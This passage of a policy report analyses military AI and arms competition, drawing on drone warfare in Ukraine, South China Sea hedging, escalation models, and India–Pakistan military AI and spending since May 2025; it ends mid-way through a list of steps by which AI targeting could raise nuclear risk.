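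A supplier that serves both rivals gains unusual influence over their rivalry. At the start of a war, it could suspend service to both, which would hurt whichever relied on it more, or cut off only one. Starlink is a partial example, because Russian troops in Ukraine had obtained terminals through intermediaries and were using the same network as Ukrainian forces. In February 2026, SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry restricted service in the country to registered terminals, which cut off many Russian units while Ukrainian ones stayed connected. Russia was never an authorised customer, so SpaceX had a simple reason to side with Ukraine. The choice would be much harder for a company with lawful contracts on both sides, and its home government might make the decision for it.

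Selling to both sides does not reliably keep the peace. According to SIPRI's arms-trade data, Russia supplied 94 per cent of Armenia's imports of major weapons and about 60 per cent of Azerbaijan's in 2011–20, yet the two went to war in 2020. Each state owned these weapons, and Russia could not switch them off. A supplier of rented AI could switch it off, but both customers would know this, and each would have a reason to build up a reserve the supplier could not reach.

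## Cheap substitutes and outside allies

A lagging state can reduce its neighbour's advantage without building or renting the same technology. It can make the advantage expensive to use, or it can find a *patron*, an outside power that arms, supplies or protects one side of a regional rivalry. Ukraine and Russia have each done both since 2022. Each lags the other in some areas. Ukraine is ahead in drone software and battlefield data, while Russia has more missiles and a larger army.

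### Raising the price of an advantage

Targeting software is only as useful as the strikes it directs, so the weaker side can try to make those strikes less effective. Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Dispersal splits troops and stores into small groups so each hit destroys less, although it also makes an army harder to command and supply. Decoys waste the other side's shots. The weaker side can also use cheap drones to threaten equipment that costs far more, or to force the defender to fire expensive missiles at them.

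None of these works for long unless its user keeps changing it. Jamming lost much of its value once pilots could steer a drone through a fibre-optic cable. Ukraine's prime minister, Serhii Koretskyi, said in November that Russian forces use "tens of thousands" of such drones, according to Myronyshena (2026) in *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*.

Decoys are the easiest to quantify. Russia launched 5,059 long-range drones in February 2026, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. About 63 per cent were of the Shahed type, an Iranian design that Russia builds as the Geran, and most of the rest were decoys. A defender that cannot tell decoys from armed drones has to shoot down about 1.6 drones for every armed one it stops. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian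 Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* concludes that in large combined attacks, the more important function of the armed drones is also to exhaust air defences, so that costlier missiles get through.

### The Lancet's record

Russia's best-documented cheap weapon is the Lancet, a loitering munition that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Russia has used it mainly against artillery, including Western-made pieces worth millions of dollars each. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026), an article published by the US Army War College, puts the Lancet's price at $30,000 to $35,000 and its hit rate at 77.7 per cent.

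Army Recognition's *Russia Launches Over 2800 Lancet Drones Targeting Ukrainian Artillery*, which relays a Russian media report of January 2025, says that 2,806 launches destroyed 738 targets and damaged 1,444, while another 417 had no confirmed result. The 77.7 per cent hit rate therefore includes every damaged target, and only 26 per cent of launches destroyed a target. At Ruzic's prices, each destroyed target cost between $114,000 and $133,000 in Lancets, not counting the reconnaissance drones that found it. That is about four times the price of one munition, but still cheap if the target was a modern howitzer.

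The true cost is probably higher. The data seem to come from LostArmour, which Shephard Media's *Russia reaches new monthly record for Lancet use in Ukraine* describes as a pro-Russian outlet. Such counts rely on published video, and a Lancet that jamming sends into an empty field is less likely to appear online than one that hits a gun. If Russia had launched twice as many Lancets as the data show and the extra ones had all missed, the hit rate would be 39 per cent and the cost per destroyed target about a quarter of a million dollars.

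The same counts suggest that the weapon's best period was short. Recorded strikes peaked at 303 in May 2024. The manufacturer, ZALA Aero, counted 2,000 uses by the end of June 2024, so a total of 2,806 by the following January implies only about 125 a month. (Ruzic dates the larger figure to mid-2024, which does not fit the manufacturer's count.) Defense Mirror's *Lancet Loitering Munitions Linked to More Than 4,000 Uses in Ukraine Conflict* implies a similar pace through most of 2025. Ukrainian gunners may have become better at hiding, or Russia may have switched to simpler drones. By the autumn of 2026 Russia was certainly using simpler drones in much greater numbers. *Russia fired nearly 8,000 Molniya and Lancet drones at Ukraine's front* (Vivdych, 2026) gives that total for a single week, relying mostly or entirely on Ukraine's General Staff, which said that its forces stopped nine in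 ten. That would leave about 800 drones that were not stopped.

### Interceptors and jet drones

Ukraine countered the Shahed with a cheap drone of its own, an electric quadcopter. Radar, cameras and microphones tracked the incoming Shahed, partly by the sound of its piston engine, and the quadcopter flew up to intercept it. A small onboard computer with machine vision guided the quadcopter through the last part of its flight, so the operator needed less skill. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026) describes the system but warns that many details about the drone war come from Ukrainian intelligence agencies, which have a stake in how people see the war.

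The interceptors worked well in the first half of 2026. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Ukraine flew nearly 55 per cent more interceptor missions in March than in February, and that by May its interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's monthly figures show the effect. In December 2025, Ukraine stopped 81 per cent of long-range drones and 987 got through. By April it was stopping 89 per cent and only about 720 got through, even though Russia had raised its launches by roughly a quarter, to about 6,600 a month.

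Russia then replaced the Geran's propeller engine with a jet. It had first done this in early 2025 with a small Chinese turbojet, which roughly doubled the drone's speed to 300–350 km/h but reduced its range and warhead size. Later models reach 650 km/h, far too fast for a quadcopter built to catch propeller aircraft. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's leaders for failing to anticipate this.

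| 2026 | Jet drones launched | Share intercepted | Number getting through |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | About 350 | – | – |
| July | About 1,500 | – | – |
| August | Over 2,800 | About 60% | About 1,100 |
| September | Over 2,730 | About 55% | About 1,200 |
| November | Up to 6,500 (forecast) | About 80% (early December) | Up to 1,300 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. The June and July launch figures come from Harasym and colleagues, and the August figures from Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 1, 2026* (2026), which quotes Ukraine's air force. Myronyshena reports the September figures and the November forecast. The prime minister, who made that forecast, put August launches at only about 530, so officials may be counting different things.

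Ukraine recovered quickly. Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*, reports that its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said on 6 December that his forces were stopping at least 80 per cent of jet drones and 95 to 100 per cent of the older kind. Muchitsch (2026), in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons*, gives a General Staff figure of 77.4 per cent. But if Russia launched as many jet drones as the prime minister expected, about as many got through in November as in September, because the larger number launched offset the much better interception rate.

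Both sides now pay more than they did in the spring. Meduza cites estimates that the new drones cost several times as much as the old ones. President Volodymyr Zelensky said Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027 (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). Ukraine spends between $2,000 and $4 million to stop each jet drone (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save*), and the few most expensive shots account for most of the cost. Stopping 5,200 drones at $2,000 each would cost about $10 million, but if one in a hundred required a $4 million missile, the total would be about $218 million.

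Cheap interceptors do not yet make most of these interceptions. F-16 fighters shoot down 40 per cent of the jet drones, and Drapatyi said that air-to-air missiles for them are in short supply. Designing a fast interceptor is possible, but NV's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* (2026) quotes a member of parliament's defence committee who says the real difficulty is mass-producing it affordably.

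Ukraine uses large numbers of drones in the same way. Russia's defence ministry claimed to have shot down 1,336 Ukrainian drones in one night in mid-November. Even if the claim is accurate, Russian air defences had to find and hit all of them.

### Does constraint produce better innovation?

Ruzic uses the Lancet to argue that constraints help an army when they force it to care about speed and cost. Sanctions and war forced Russia to accept technical risk, test weapons in combat and pass improvements straight from the manufacturer to the troops, sometimes within weeks. Well-funded Western programmes, with their review stages, take five to ten years. Ruzic does not claim that poverty itself helps, since a shortage of key technology or talent can weaken an army.

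This qualification makes the claim hard to test, because the only way to tell whether a constraint was the useful kind is to see whether the army adapted.

The study also has a selection problem, since it includes the Lancet because the weapon succeeded. Suppose 4 of 20 states under severe constraints adapt, as do 6 of 20 states with plenty of money. A researcher who looks only at the first 4 will find that hardship preceded every success, even though the constrained states adapted less often (20 per cent against 30). Armenia, which had strong reasons to adapt before 2020 but did not, is one of the missing cases.

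Ruzic's other examples also fit the theory badly. Ruzic describes China as combining fast fielding with ample resources, so an army can evidently adopt these habits without hardship. Ruzic also presents the Replicator Initiative as a model of quick delivery, but it fell far short of its target. The Lancet contains smuggled Nvidia processors, and Ukraine gets some of its AI-guided weapons from Perennial Autonomy, an American company founded, according to Janes, by former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Both constrained armies were using the products of a rich country's research.

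War may explain fast adaptation better than scarcity does. An army in combat finds out every day which of its weapons fail, and its officials have a strong reason to skip paperwork. Ruzic argues that Ukraine's system depends on a threat to the country's existence and would not survive as a peacetime model. A proper test would compare every state that came under sanctions or faced a stronger neighbour, including those that lost, with similar states that faced neither. Until someone does this, the safer conclusion is that quick feedback and a tolerance for imperfect equipment speed up adaptation, whatever the budget.

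### When a state needs a patron

Some threats, such as ballistic missiles, have no cheap countermeasure. In April 2026, Ukraine stopped 89 per cent of drones but only 17 per cent of ballistic missiles, down from an average of 37 per cent in the first three months of the year. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung links the fall to a shortage of interceptors, including those for the American Patriot system, after heavy use in the war with Iran. Ukrainian cities were therefore less safe partly because their main supplier had fought a war elsewhere. *Ukraine's sky has two kinds of threats now* (Zoria, 2026) reports that the defence ministry is asking allies to make up the shortage.

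Outside help can also be a step towards domestic production. Russia could not make large numbers of one-way attack drones at first, so it turned to Iran for the technology and then built up its own capacity (McAuliffe, 2026, *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*). The Geran began this way, so a cheap substitute can sometimes come from an outside ally.

### How Southeast Asian states spread their risks

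The states that face China in the South China Sea differ in their choice of allies and arms suppliers. The Philippines relies heavily on its mutual defence treaty with the United States, though it has also bought anti-ship missiles from India. It tracks ships with uncrewed boats and with satellite data on the ships' radio emissions, and in late 2024 the US government gave its forces some newer commercial equipment, according to Morgan's *Harnessing Innovation*. Vietnam rejects military alliances as a matter of policy and for decades bought most of its heavy weapons from Russia. Malaysia has Chinese-built patrol ships and has ordered Turkish drones. Singapore buys American fighters but keeps its choice of software suppliers open.

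Political scientists call the less committed approach *hedging*. A state that hedges avoids tying itself to one great power in case that power abandons it or drags it into a war. Aman, Roslam and Krishnan (2026), in *Emerging Military Technologies in the U.S.–China Rivalry*, consider hedging a rational response to uncertainty. They also find that most members of ASEAN, the regional association, have little technical capacity of their own, depend on foreign suppliers and own systems that connect poorly. The study relies on policy documents, so it is better evidence of how governments describe these problems than of how much the problems matter.

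Buying from several suppliers protects a state if one of them cuts it off, but it makes the state's equipment harder to connect. AI makes this problem worse because a decision-support system needs data from every sensor. Linking three systems from different makers takes up to three connections, but linking six takes up to 15, and a small ministry has few engineers to build them. Libya's Khalifa Haftar had a similar difficulty with several patrons at once.

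A closer partnership also has limits. Morgan explains that the main American channel for government arms sales is meant for equipment the Pentagon has formally adopted, so new commercial products often do not qualify, and partners go without or buy elsewhere. Morgan expects AI to help small forces most in local incidents, such as a standoff over a shoal, while the more advanced military would benefit more in a large war. That seems plausible, but Morgan's accounts of how such tools might have changed particular incidents are imagined. Morgan also reports that Chinese harassment has increased despite more than a decade of growing American assistance.

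### Five kinds of third-party state

States outside the great-power contest have options besides choosing a side. In *Unintended Beneficiaries of Military AI*, Cai and Zhang (2025) sort these states into five groups by their technological base and chosen strategic position.

| Group | Examples | How they gain capability or influence |
|---|---|---|
| US allies | Japan, Australia | Develop weapons jointly and share data |
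| Transfer recipients | Pakistan, United Arab Emirates | Adapt imported technology to their own needs |
| Hedgers | Singapore, India | Buy from several suppliers, especially software services |
| Chokepoint controllers | Netherlands, South Korea | Make something that others' AI industries need |
| Autonomous developers | France | Pursue their own systems to stay independent |

A country that buys drone technology can adapt it for other weapons. After the United Arab Emirates imported drone technology from Türkiye and China, its state-owned arms group EDGE applied the algorithms to ground robots, patrol boats and air defence. Nuclear or missile technology can rarely be adapted this way, because each part needs its own specialists and factories.

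The groups overlap because some describe what a state has and others describe what it chooses. South Korea controls part of the supply of memory chips and is also an American ally. India hedges and also develops its own weapons. The typology is therefore more useful as a list of strategies that a state can combine than as a way to classify states.

Influence over a supply chain may also give a country little direct help against a neighbour. The Netherlands has bargaining power because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-making machines. South Korea's memory chip industry offers no direct defence against North Korean artillery, but it gives the United States and other customers another reason to care what happens to South Korea.

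Cai and Zhang argue that cheap copying and general-purpose algorithms are breaking up the great powers' technological monopolies. As their leading example, they attribute Azerbaijan's 2020 victory to drone swarms with AI target recognition. But human crews flew the TB2 drones as part of Türkiye's force package, so the war is better evidence for the value of a patron than for the spread of AI.

### From a local gap to a wider crisis

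Patrons narrow the gap in AI capability, but they also bring their own rivalries. In March 2024, two Chinese coast guard ships fired water cannon at a Philippine supply boat near Second Thomas Shoal and injured four sailors. This raised the question of whether the United States would have to intervene. Hosting a patron's technology can also be dangerous. Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* points out that the Amazon data centres Iran struck in Bahrain and the Emirates served clients "across the geopolitical spectrum".

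Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, try to break this danger into parts. Their first model follows a single regional conflict as it grows into a war between great powers:

P = R<sub>conflict</sub> × R<sub>involvement</sub> × R<sub>escalation</sub> × (1 − R<sub>de-escalation</sub>)

The four factors are the rate of regional conflict, the chance that great powers join on opposing sides, the chance that their involvement creates pressure to escalate, and the chance that efforts to calm the crisis fail. Because the first factor is a rate, the product is the overall rate of great-power war arising from regional conflicts, although the paper labels it the probability of great-power war *given* a regional conflict.

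Kempkey and colleagues do not put numbers into the formula, but invented ones can illustrate it. Suppose two neighbours have a 20 per cent chance of a serious conflict in a given year, great powers would take opposing sides in half of such conflicts, 20 per cent of those would escalate dangerously, and efforts to calm them would then fail 5 per cent of the time. The yearly risk is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05, or one in 1,000. If AI raised involvement to 60 per cent, escalation to 30 and failure to 10, the risk would be 3.6 times as high, about one in 280. The failure rate adds most to the risk in this example because it doubles, even though the success rate only falls from 95 to 90 per cent.

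The evidence for the four links is uneven:

| Link | Evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Regional conflict | 61 conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since records began in 1946; about 5% of pairs of states account for a disproportionate share of wars | Whether AI will make such conflicts more common |
| Great-power involvement | Korea, the 1973 Middle East war and Angola; at least six outside states in Sudan's civil war | That AI makes involvement cheaper and easier to deny, and so more frequent |
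| Escalation | Great powers' promises to defend allies failed to stop an adversary's escalation in 41.4% of 58 cases | That autonomous weapons and shorter decision times will make it more likely |
| Failed de-escalation | No direct war between the superpowers in dozens of Cold War proxy conflicts | That the old means of restraint will work less well |

The 41.4 per cent figure cannot go directly into the formula because it measures how often a patron's promise failed to deter an adversary, and several more steps would have to follow before the patrons fought each other. The paper also cites 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American early-warning systems between 1977 and 1984, but those concern accidental nuclear war and provide little evidence about proxy conflicts.

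Much of the argument depends on how to interpret the fact that no Cold War proxy conflict became a superpower war. Kempkey and colleagues infer that the risk was high and that crisis management kept it in check, through direct communication, hours in which to decide, and some distance between patrons and the forces they backed. The record is equally compatible with a low risk of escalation, because it constrains only the product of the later links' probabilities, not each probability separately. Even the product is only loosely constrained. If there were 40 such conflicts and each had a 7 per cent chance of becoming a superpower war, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that none would.

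The paper also gives the opposing case. Patrons often use proxies to avoid fighting each other, as Russia did in eastern Ukraine from 2014, and tensions with NATO escalated only when Russia abandoned that approach in 2022. Deeper involvement might therefore come with less escalation, so a forecaster who raises the estimates for both could overstate the danger. AI may improve early warning as well as spread disinformation. Kempkey and colleagues rate an overall increase as "somewhat likely", but stress that the rating refers to the direction of change, not its size, and accept that the increase may be small.

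The paper's second model covers conflicts that don't escalate themselves but make other crises worse. It multiplies the usual rate of great-power crises by the share that become wars, and then by an "instability effect", where 1 means no effect. If regional wars raised this multiplier to 1.2, the risk of great-power war would rise by a fifth, even if no patron fought in any of them. One way regional wars could raise it is by spreading military technology and experience. The paper estimates that China supplies 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and it describes a network in which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange battlefield lessons. It treats the spread of these capabilities as nearly certain, but their effect on the chance of great-power war as an open question.

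A state can also change patrons. In 2023, while Armenia's patron, Russia, was preoccupied with its war in Ukraine, Azerbaijan attacked again and took the rest of Nagorno-Karabakh, and Armenia turned towards Western partners whose commitments are untested. A patron's distraction can shift the local balance as suddenly as a new weapon can, and a neighbour can see it coming far more easily than it can see an improvement in software.

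## India and Pakistan since the fighting of May 2025

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025 with weapons from at least six other countries, and both have continued to buy weapons since. India is much richer than Pakistan and has described its military AI in some detail, but it lost fighter aircraft on the first night of the fighting.

### An eightfold gap that shrinks at the border

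In the 2025–26 financial year, India budgeted about $81 billion for defence and Pakistan about $9 billion. Both then raised their budgets sharply. India's rose by 15.19 per cent to 7.85 trillion rupees, according to *Defence in Union Budget 2026–27* (PIB, 2026), a summary from the Indian government's press office. *Defence budget raised by 17.6%* (Yousaf, 2026) gives India's new budget as about $86 billion and Pakistan's as 3.01 trillion Pakistani rupees.

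India's total includes pensions, which make up almost 22 per cent of it, while Pakistan's excludes both pensions and its Armed Forces Development Programme. Including them would raise Pakistan's total by 38 per cent. SIPRI's *Trends in world military expenditure, 2025* (2026) provides a fairer comparison, with $92.1 billion for India and $11.9 billion for Pakistan, a ratio of nearly eight to one.

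Pakistan's spending grew faster than India's in 2025, by 11 per cent after inflation compared with 8.9 per cent. But India started so far ahead that the gap still widened by roughly $6 billion. Pakistan would have had to raise its spending by about 70 per cent to keep the gap the same in dollars.

India spends nearly eight times as much as Pakistan on its military, but its lead at their border is much smaller because it also prepares for a war with China. Before 2020, 12 Indian army divisions faced China and 25 faced Pakistan. After Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in Ladakh that year, India moved part of its attacking force to the Chinese border. If it recalled every formation that covers both fronts, it could bring about 29 divisions against Pakistan, which has 27. In the autumn of 2025, India had 29 fighter squadrons for both fronts and Pakistan had about 21.

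China also supplies most of Pakistan's new weapons, so a Chinese technical advance can affect India both on its northern border and through Pakistan. Pakistan then sees India's response to China as a threat, whatever its purpose. SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, quoted in Free Press Journal's *India expands nuclear arsenal to 190 warheads* (2026), describes India's nuclear modernisation as increasingly focused on weapons that can reach all of China. Many of these weapons could also reach Pakistan. In Richardson's model, arms levels among three states can fail to stabilise even when they would for any two of those states alone, and India's position between China and Pakistan resembles that case.

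### Programmes in use and programmes on paper

In 2019, India set up a Defence AI Council, chaired by the defence minister, and a Defence AI Project Agency. Pakistan's air force opened its Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Computing a year later. The timing alone is weak evidence that Pakistan was responding to India, since many armed forces founded such bodies around then. But Khan (2026) concludes in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* that Pakistan's army is investing in AI surveillance, cyber capabilities and drones mainly to counter India's growing technological lead.

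| | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Used in combat | 23 linked army applications; Akashteer air defence network; Israeli attack drones | Chinese fighters with radar aircraft; Turkish drones |
| Shown in exercises or displays | – | AI-enabled air exercise, February 2026; Chinese and Turkish drones and air defences, September 2026 |
| Ordered or announced | Military language model; AI cells; autonomous weapons; 52 satellites | 100,000 small attack drones; an American drone order; Chinese stealth fighters |
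| Main suppliers | Indian firms, Russia, France, Israel, United States | China, Türkiye |

India has a stronger domestic defence industry than Pakistan. Ranjan (2026), in *Algorithms are the new ammunition. Atmanirbharta now means owning the code*, counts some 650 contracts between India's defence innovation scheme and start-ups. About three quarters of India's 2026–27 budget for new military equipment is reserved for Indian industry. However, a contract with a start-up does not mean that a brigade has a working system, so the number of contracts that have delivered one would be a better measure.

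Pakistan depends more on imports than India does. *Cash-strapped Pakistan’s jet, missile display exposes reliance on China, Turkey* (Hindustan Times, 2026) lists J-10 fighters and Wing Loong drones from China and Akinci drones from Türkiye among the equipment Pakistan displayed. The display shows that Pakistan has these aircraft, but not that they can exchange data with each other. The air force's February exercise, Golden Eagle, is somewhat better evidence that they can, because it involved flying crewed aircraft together with strike drones while an opponent jammed them.

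The air force's AI centre works on threat recognition, electronic warfare and combining sensor data. According to South Asian Voices, a Stimson Center website on the region's security, the centre concentrates on local development and training, with some research exchanges with China.

Some announced systems may not be ready for a long time. An Indian general said in October 2025 that the army's own language model would be fully functional in six months, after testing. South Asian Voices reports that Pakistan confirmed in June 2025 that it planned to acquire 40 Chinese J-35 stealth fighters, but a year later Yousaf described buying such aircraft as only a possibility.

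### Four days in May

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed militants backed by Pakistan, which denied any involvement.

On the night of 6–7 May 2025, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir in an operation it called Sindoor. The Indian government's Press Information Bureau said several intelligence agencies had confirmed that the sites were militant camps. In a second document, it said the air force had jammed Pakistan's Chinese-supplied air defences and finished the mission in 23 minutes.

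In the large air battle that followed, 125 aircraft fought at ranges of more than 160 kilometres, according to South Asian Voices. By Pakistan's account, its Chinese-designed J-10C and JF-17 fighters fired long-range PL-15 missiles with help from Swedish-made radar aircraft. The radar aircraft can stay well back and send a target's position to a fighter over a data link, so the fighter can approach without revealing itself by switching on its own radar. How much Pakistan's success depended on this link is still uncertain, because both air forces keep the details secret. India's chief of defence staff, Anil Chauhan, later acknowledged that India had lost aircraft. He said the air force had corrected a tactical mistake and flown its jets again two days later.

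Both sides used drones heavily on 8 and 9 May. India sent Israeli-made Harop loitering munitions against Pakistani air defences, and Pakistan said it shot down at least 25. India reported 300 to 400 Pakistani drones over 36 places in a single night. Counting how many drones the defenders stopped can be misleading. Khan explains that both countries first used drones to test each other's radars and map each other's air defences. A cheap drone used this way succeeds if it makes a hidden radar switch on, even if a missile then destroys it.

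On 10 May, India fired long-range missiles at Pakistani air bases, and Pakistan attacked Indian bases with missiles and drones. A ceasefire began the same day. According to SIPRI's yearbook, the conflict was the first in which the two countries combined cyber operations with fighting.

The governments still disagree about much of this:

| Question | Indian account | Pakistani account |
|---|---|---|
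| What India hit on 7 May | Militant camps, with little harm to civilians | Mosques and homes, killing civilians |
| Indian aircraft lost | Some, but no official total | As many as seven, including four French-made Rafales |
| Pakistani aircraft shot down | At least five fighters and one larger aircraft | None |
| Pakistani drone attacks | Indian defences stopped them | Denied the attacks of 8–9 May; claimed hits on Indian bases on 10 May |
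| Chinese help | Open and covert, including live information | Chinese equipment, but Pakistan's own operation |
| Ceasefire | The two militaries arranged it directly | The United States mediated |

Fabricated videos and false claims circulated in both countries, so online footage is little help in answering most of these questions. Wreckage is more reliable, and Indian forces recovered pieces of PL-15 missiles and Turkish-made drones, according to India's Press Information Bureau. The debris confirms that Pakistan used these weapons, but not whether they hit anything.

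The dispute over Chinese help depends partly on what counts as help. Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the Indian army's information systems during the fighting, said that China had supported Pakistan both openly and covertly. South Asian Voices finds no sign that the two countries share operational systems or real-time data links. Both claims could be true, since China could have passed on satellite images or warnings without connecting its networks to Pakistan's.

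### What the Indian software did

The fullest public description of AI in the fighting comes from Sahni, who briefed reporters in October 2025. ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India’s first AI-enabled operation* and Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025) report that the army combined about 23 applications into a single picture of operations, intelligence and supplies. Small language models helped to collate the data, and AI helped officers review the events of the previous three hours. Heat maps showed commanders where to send resources. Another application forecast the weather deep inside Pakistan so that artillery crews could allow for the wind at long range.

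The Indian Army's most important targeting tool analysed electronic signals. Its developers trained it on about 26 years of data about Pakistani sensors, including their frequencies, movements and parent units. It predicted where a particular gun or missile unit would be. The army modified the application during the operation, according to Asianet Newsable's *How AI helped Indian Army achieve over 94 percent accuracy*, and few other military systems can change so much within a four-day war.

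ThePrint gives the tool's accuracy as 94 per cent and Rediff as more than 90. Neither figure means much unless we know what it measures. If the software checked 1,000 possible sites, 50 of which held a missile unit, and classified 94 per cent of both the occupied and the empty sites correctly, it would find 47 of the 50 units but also flag 57 empty sites. Fewer than half of its alerts would be right, so an officer would have to check each one against other intelligence before firing. Sahni said that humans stayed involved in decisions throughout.

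Sahni described a decision-support system for the army in which no software chose targets on its own. South Asian Voices goes beyond the evidence when it describes strikes on cities and bases "using artificial intelligence (AI) targeting". The site also repeats an Indian claim that Akashteer, which links air defence radars and weapons, is fully autonomous. That claim is hard to reconcile with Sahni's account of human control.

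India probably led in software for analysing the ground battle, but Pakistan seems to have done better in the first air battle, where missile quality and the connections between aircraft mattered more. One overall score for each country's military AI would hide this difference. It would also favour India merely because its army has chosen to publicise its tools.

The army's use of its digital systems has since spread. Sahni reported a 1,200 per cent increase in users, to 13 times the earlier number, and a 620 per cent increase in data storage. These figures suggest real adoption, but if the systems had very few users at the start, they may still reach only a small part of an army of more than a million.

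### Which purchases were responses?

India's defence budget had been growing by about 8.6 per cent a year since 2013–14, not adjusted for inflation, so increases after the fighting are not necessarily a response to it. At that rate the budget would have reached about 7.4 trillion rupees in 2026–27, but the government asked for 7.85 trillion. The difference, about $5 billion, is a rough estimate of what the fighting added. It may be too high, because some of the extra money pays for forces that face China.

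Some Indian spending was clearly a response to the fighting. The Week's *How Operation Sindoor shaped India’s defence budget* (2026) reports that, according to the defence ministry, the budget increase also covers emergency purchases of arms and ammunition after the operation. SIPRI found that India had revised its 2025 spending on military aircraft systems upward by 50 per cent from the original budget, and its air force's operating and personnel costs by 18 per cent.

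SIPRI attributes most of Pakistan's 2025 increase in military spending to new orders for Chinese aircraft and missiles after the fighting, and to payments on older contracts that were nearly complete. The motives behind the next budget are more mixed. Defence Minister Khawaja Asif cited both India's "aggressive designs" and the conflict between Iran, Israel and the United States. Pakistan also faced a surge in militant attacks and repeated clashes on the Afghan border.

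| Step | Reason to see a response | Reason to see an existing plan | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's emergency arms purchases, 2025 | The ministry links them to the fighting | – | Response |
| India's approval of a plan to build a stealth fighter, May 2025 | Came within weeks of the ceasefire | The project was years old, and China already has such aircraft | Existing plan |
| India's 52 satellites | India sped up the schedule | The programme predates the fighting | Existing plan, faster |
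| Pakistan's new Chinese orders, 2025 | SIPRI links them to the fighting | Pakistan was already replacing old aircraft | Mostly response |
| Pakistan's rocket force command, August 2025 | Came three months after India's missile strikes | Pakistan already had the rockets | Response with existing weapons |
| Pakistan's interest in J-35 fighters | Pakistan confirmed the plan in June 2025 | The air force had announced its interest in January 2024 | Existing plan |

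Pakistan's largest drone deals came more than a year later. On 18 September 2026, the Turkish company Pasifik Teknoloji agreed to supply 100,000 FPV attack drones over three years to a Pakistani state electronics company. Turktime's *Savunma sanayiinde dev ihracat* identifies the drone as the Merküt. Hasnain, a retired Indian general who once commanded the army corps in Srinagar, reports in *Beyond Conventional War* that the agreement provides for local assembly and production. He worries less about the conventional balance than about cheap drones in the hands of militants.

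The order for 100,000 drones is large for South Asia but modest compared with use in the war in Ukraine, where Russia fired nearly 8,000 Molniya and Lancet drones in one week. At that rate, the order would last about three months. Pakistan will have to start training pilots long before the last delivery. Small drones suit the short distances along the border with India and would be equally useful against militants in the west. The agreement is probably a response to both neighbours and to lessons from the war in Ukraine.

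Two days earlier, Pakistan's army had met a delegation from the American drone company Powerus. *US Drone Maker Powerus Signs MOU with Pakistan Army, Gets Initial Order* (Shahid, 2026) reports that a co-founder confirmed a first order but would not disclose its value. Powerus also sells to India, according to *Pakistan’s new drone deal is with Trump-backed firm also selling to India* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026), so the two rivals may come to share a supplier.

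Some reported deployments are less certain than others. In August 2026, the Indian news site Moneycontrol Hindi relayed intelligence reports that Pakistan had deployed TB2 drones near the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, with ground stations around Muzaffarabad and Kotli. The intelligence sources are unnamed, and officials in either country may gain from overstating how close the other's forces are.

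The two countries also changed how they plan to fight. India declared that it would treat any future terrorist attack as an act of war, which leaves its leaders less room to hold back after an attack. Air Marshal Ashutosh Dixit of India said in June 2025 that the side that could observe, decide and act fastest would win future wars. Pakistan put its conventional rockets, which have ranges of up to 750 kilometres, under the new command. This would allow it to answer Indian missile strikes without using aircraft or nuclear weapons.

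Business Today's *Powerus Pakistan drone deal ups stakes* (2026) reports that Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, has denied that the country is in an arms race with India. By Wallace's definition he may be right. Pakistan's military spending rose 11 per cent in 2025, just above the 10 per cent threshold, but India's rose by less than 10 per cent, and military spending in South Asia grew by only about 3 per cent a year between 2016 and 2025. The competition still resembles an arms race, because several purchases and one new command were direct responses to the other side's actions. The fighting seems to have sped up existing plans more often than it prompted new ones.

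### How a conventional gap becomes a nuclear problem

SIPRI (2026) estimates that India had 190 nuclear warheads in January 2026 and Pakistan 170. India's declared policy is not to use nuclear weapons first, but to retaliate massively if attacked with them. Pakistan keeps the option of using them first if its survival is at risk, mainly because it expects to be weaker in a long conventional war.

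Pakistan has already responded to an Indian conventional war plan by developing a nuclear weapon. From 2004, India developed a plan called Cold Start, in which brigade-sized groups would make quick, shallow advances before Pakistan could fully mobilise. In 2011 Pakistan tested the Nasr, a nuclear-capable missile with a range of only 60 to 70 kilometres, which it could use against such an advance. India then turned to limited strikes from the air and by special forces, meant to hurt Pakistan without seizing territory, because a seizure might trigger a nuclear response. India's 2025 operation was the largest of these strikes.

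AI could make this competition more dangerous without any software controlling nuclear weapons. The mechanism has several steps:

1. India gets better at finding mobile equipment. Satellites and drones collect images and signals, and software searches them for launchers, radars and headquarters.
2. Pakistan's officers realise that the software could find nuclear missiles as well as ordinary guns. They cannot tell how good it is, so they assume that it works well.
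3. A conventional attack begins. Some of its targets are air bases or command centres that also serve nuclear forces, and Pakistan must decide quickly whether India is trying to disarm it.
4. To protect its missiles, Pakistan moves them out of their bases early, prepares them for use or lets more junior commanders fire them. It might also threaten to use them at an earlier stage of the war.
5. India detects these preparations and may think that a nuclear attack is coming, which gives it a reason to strike the launchers first.

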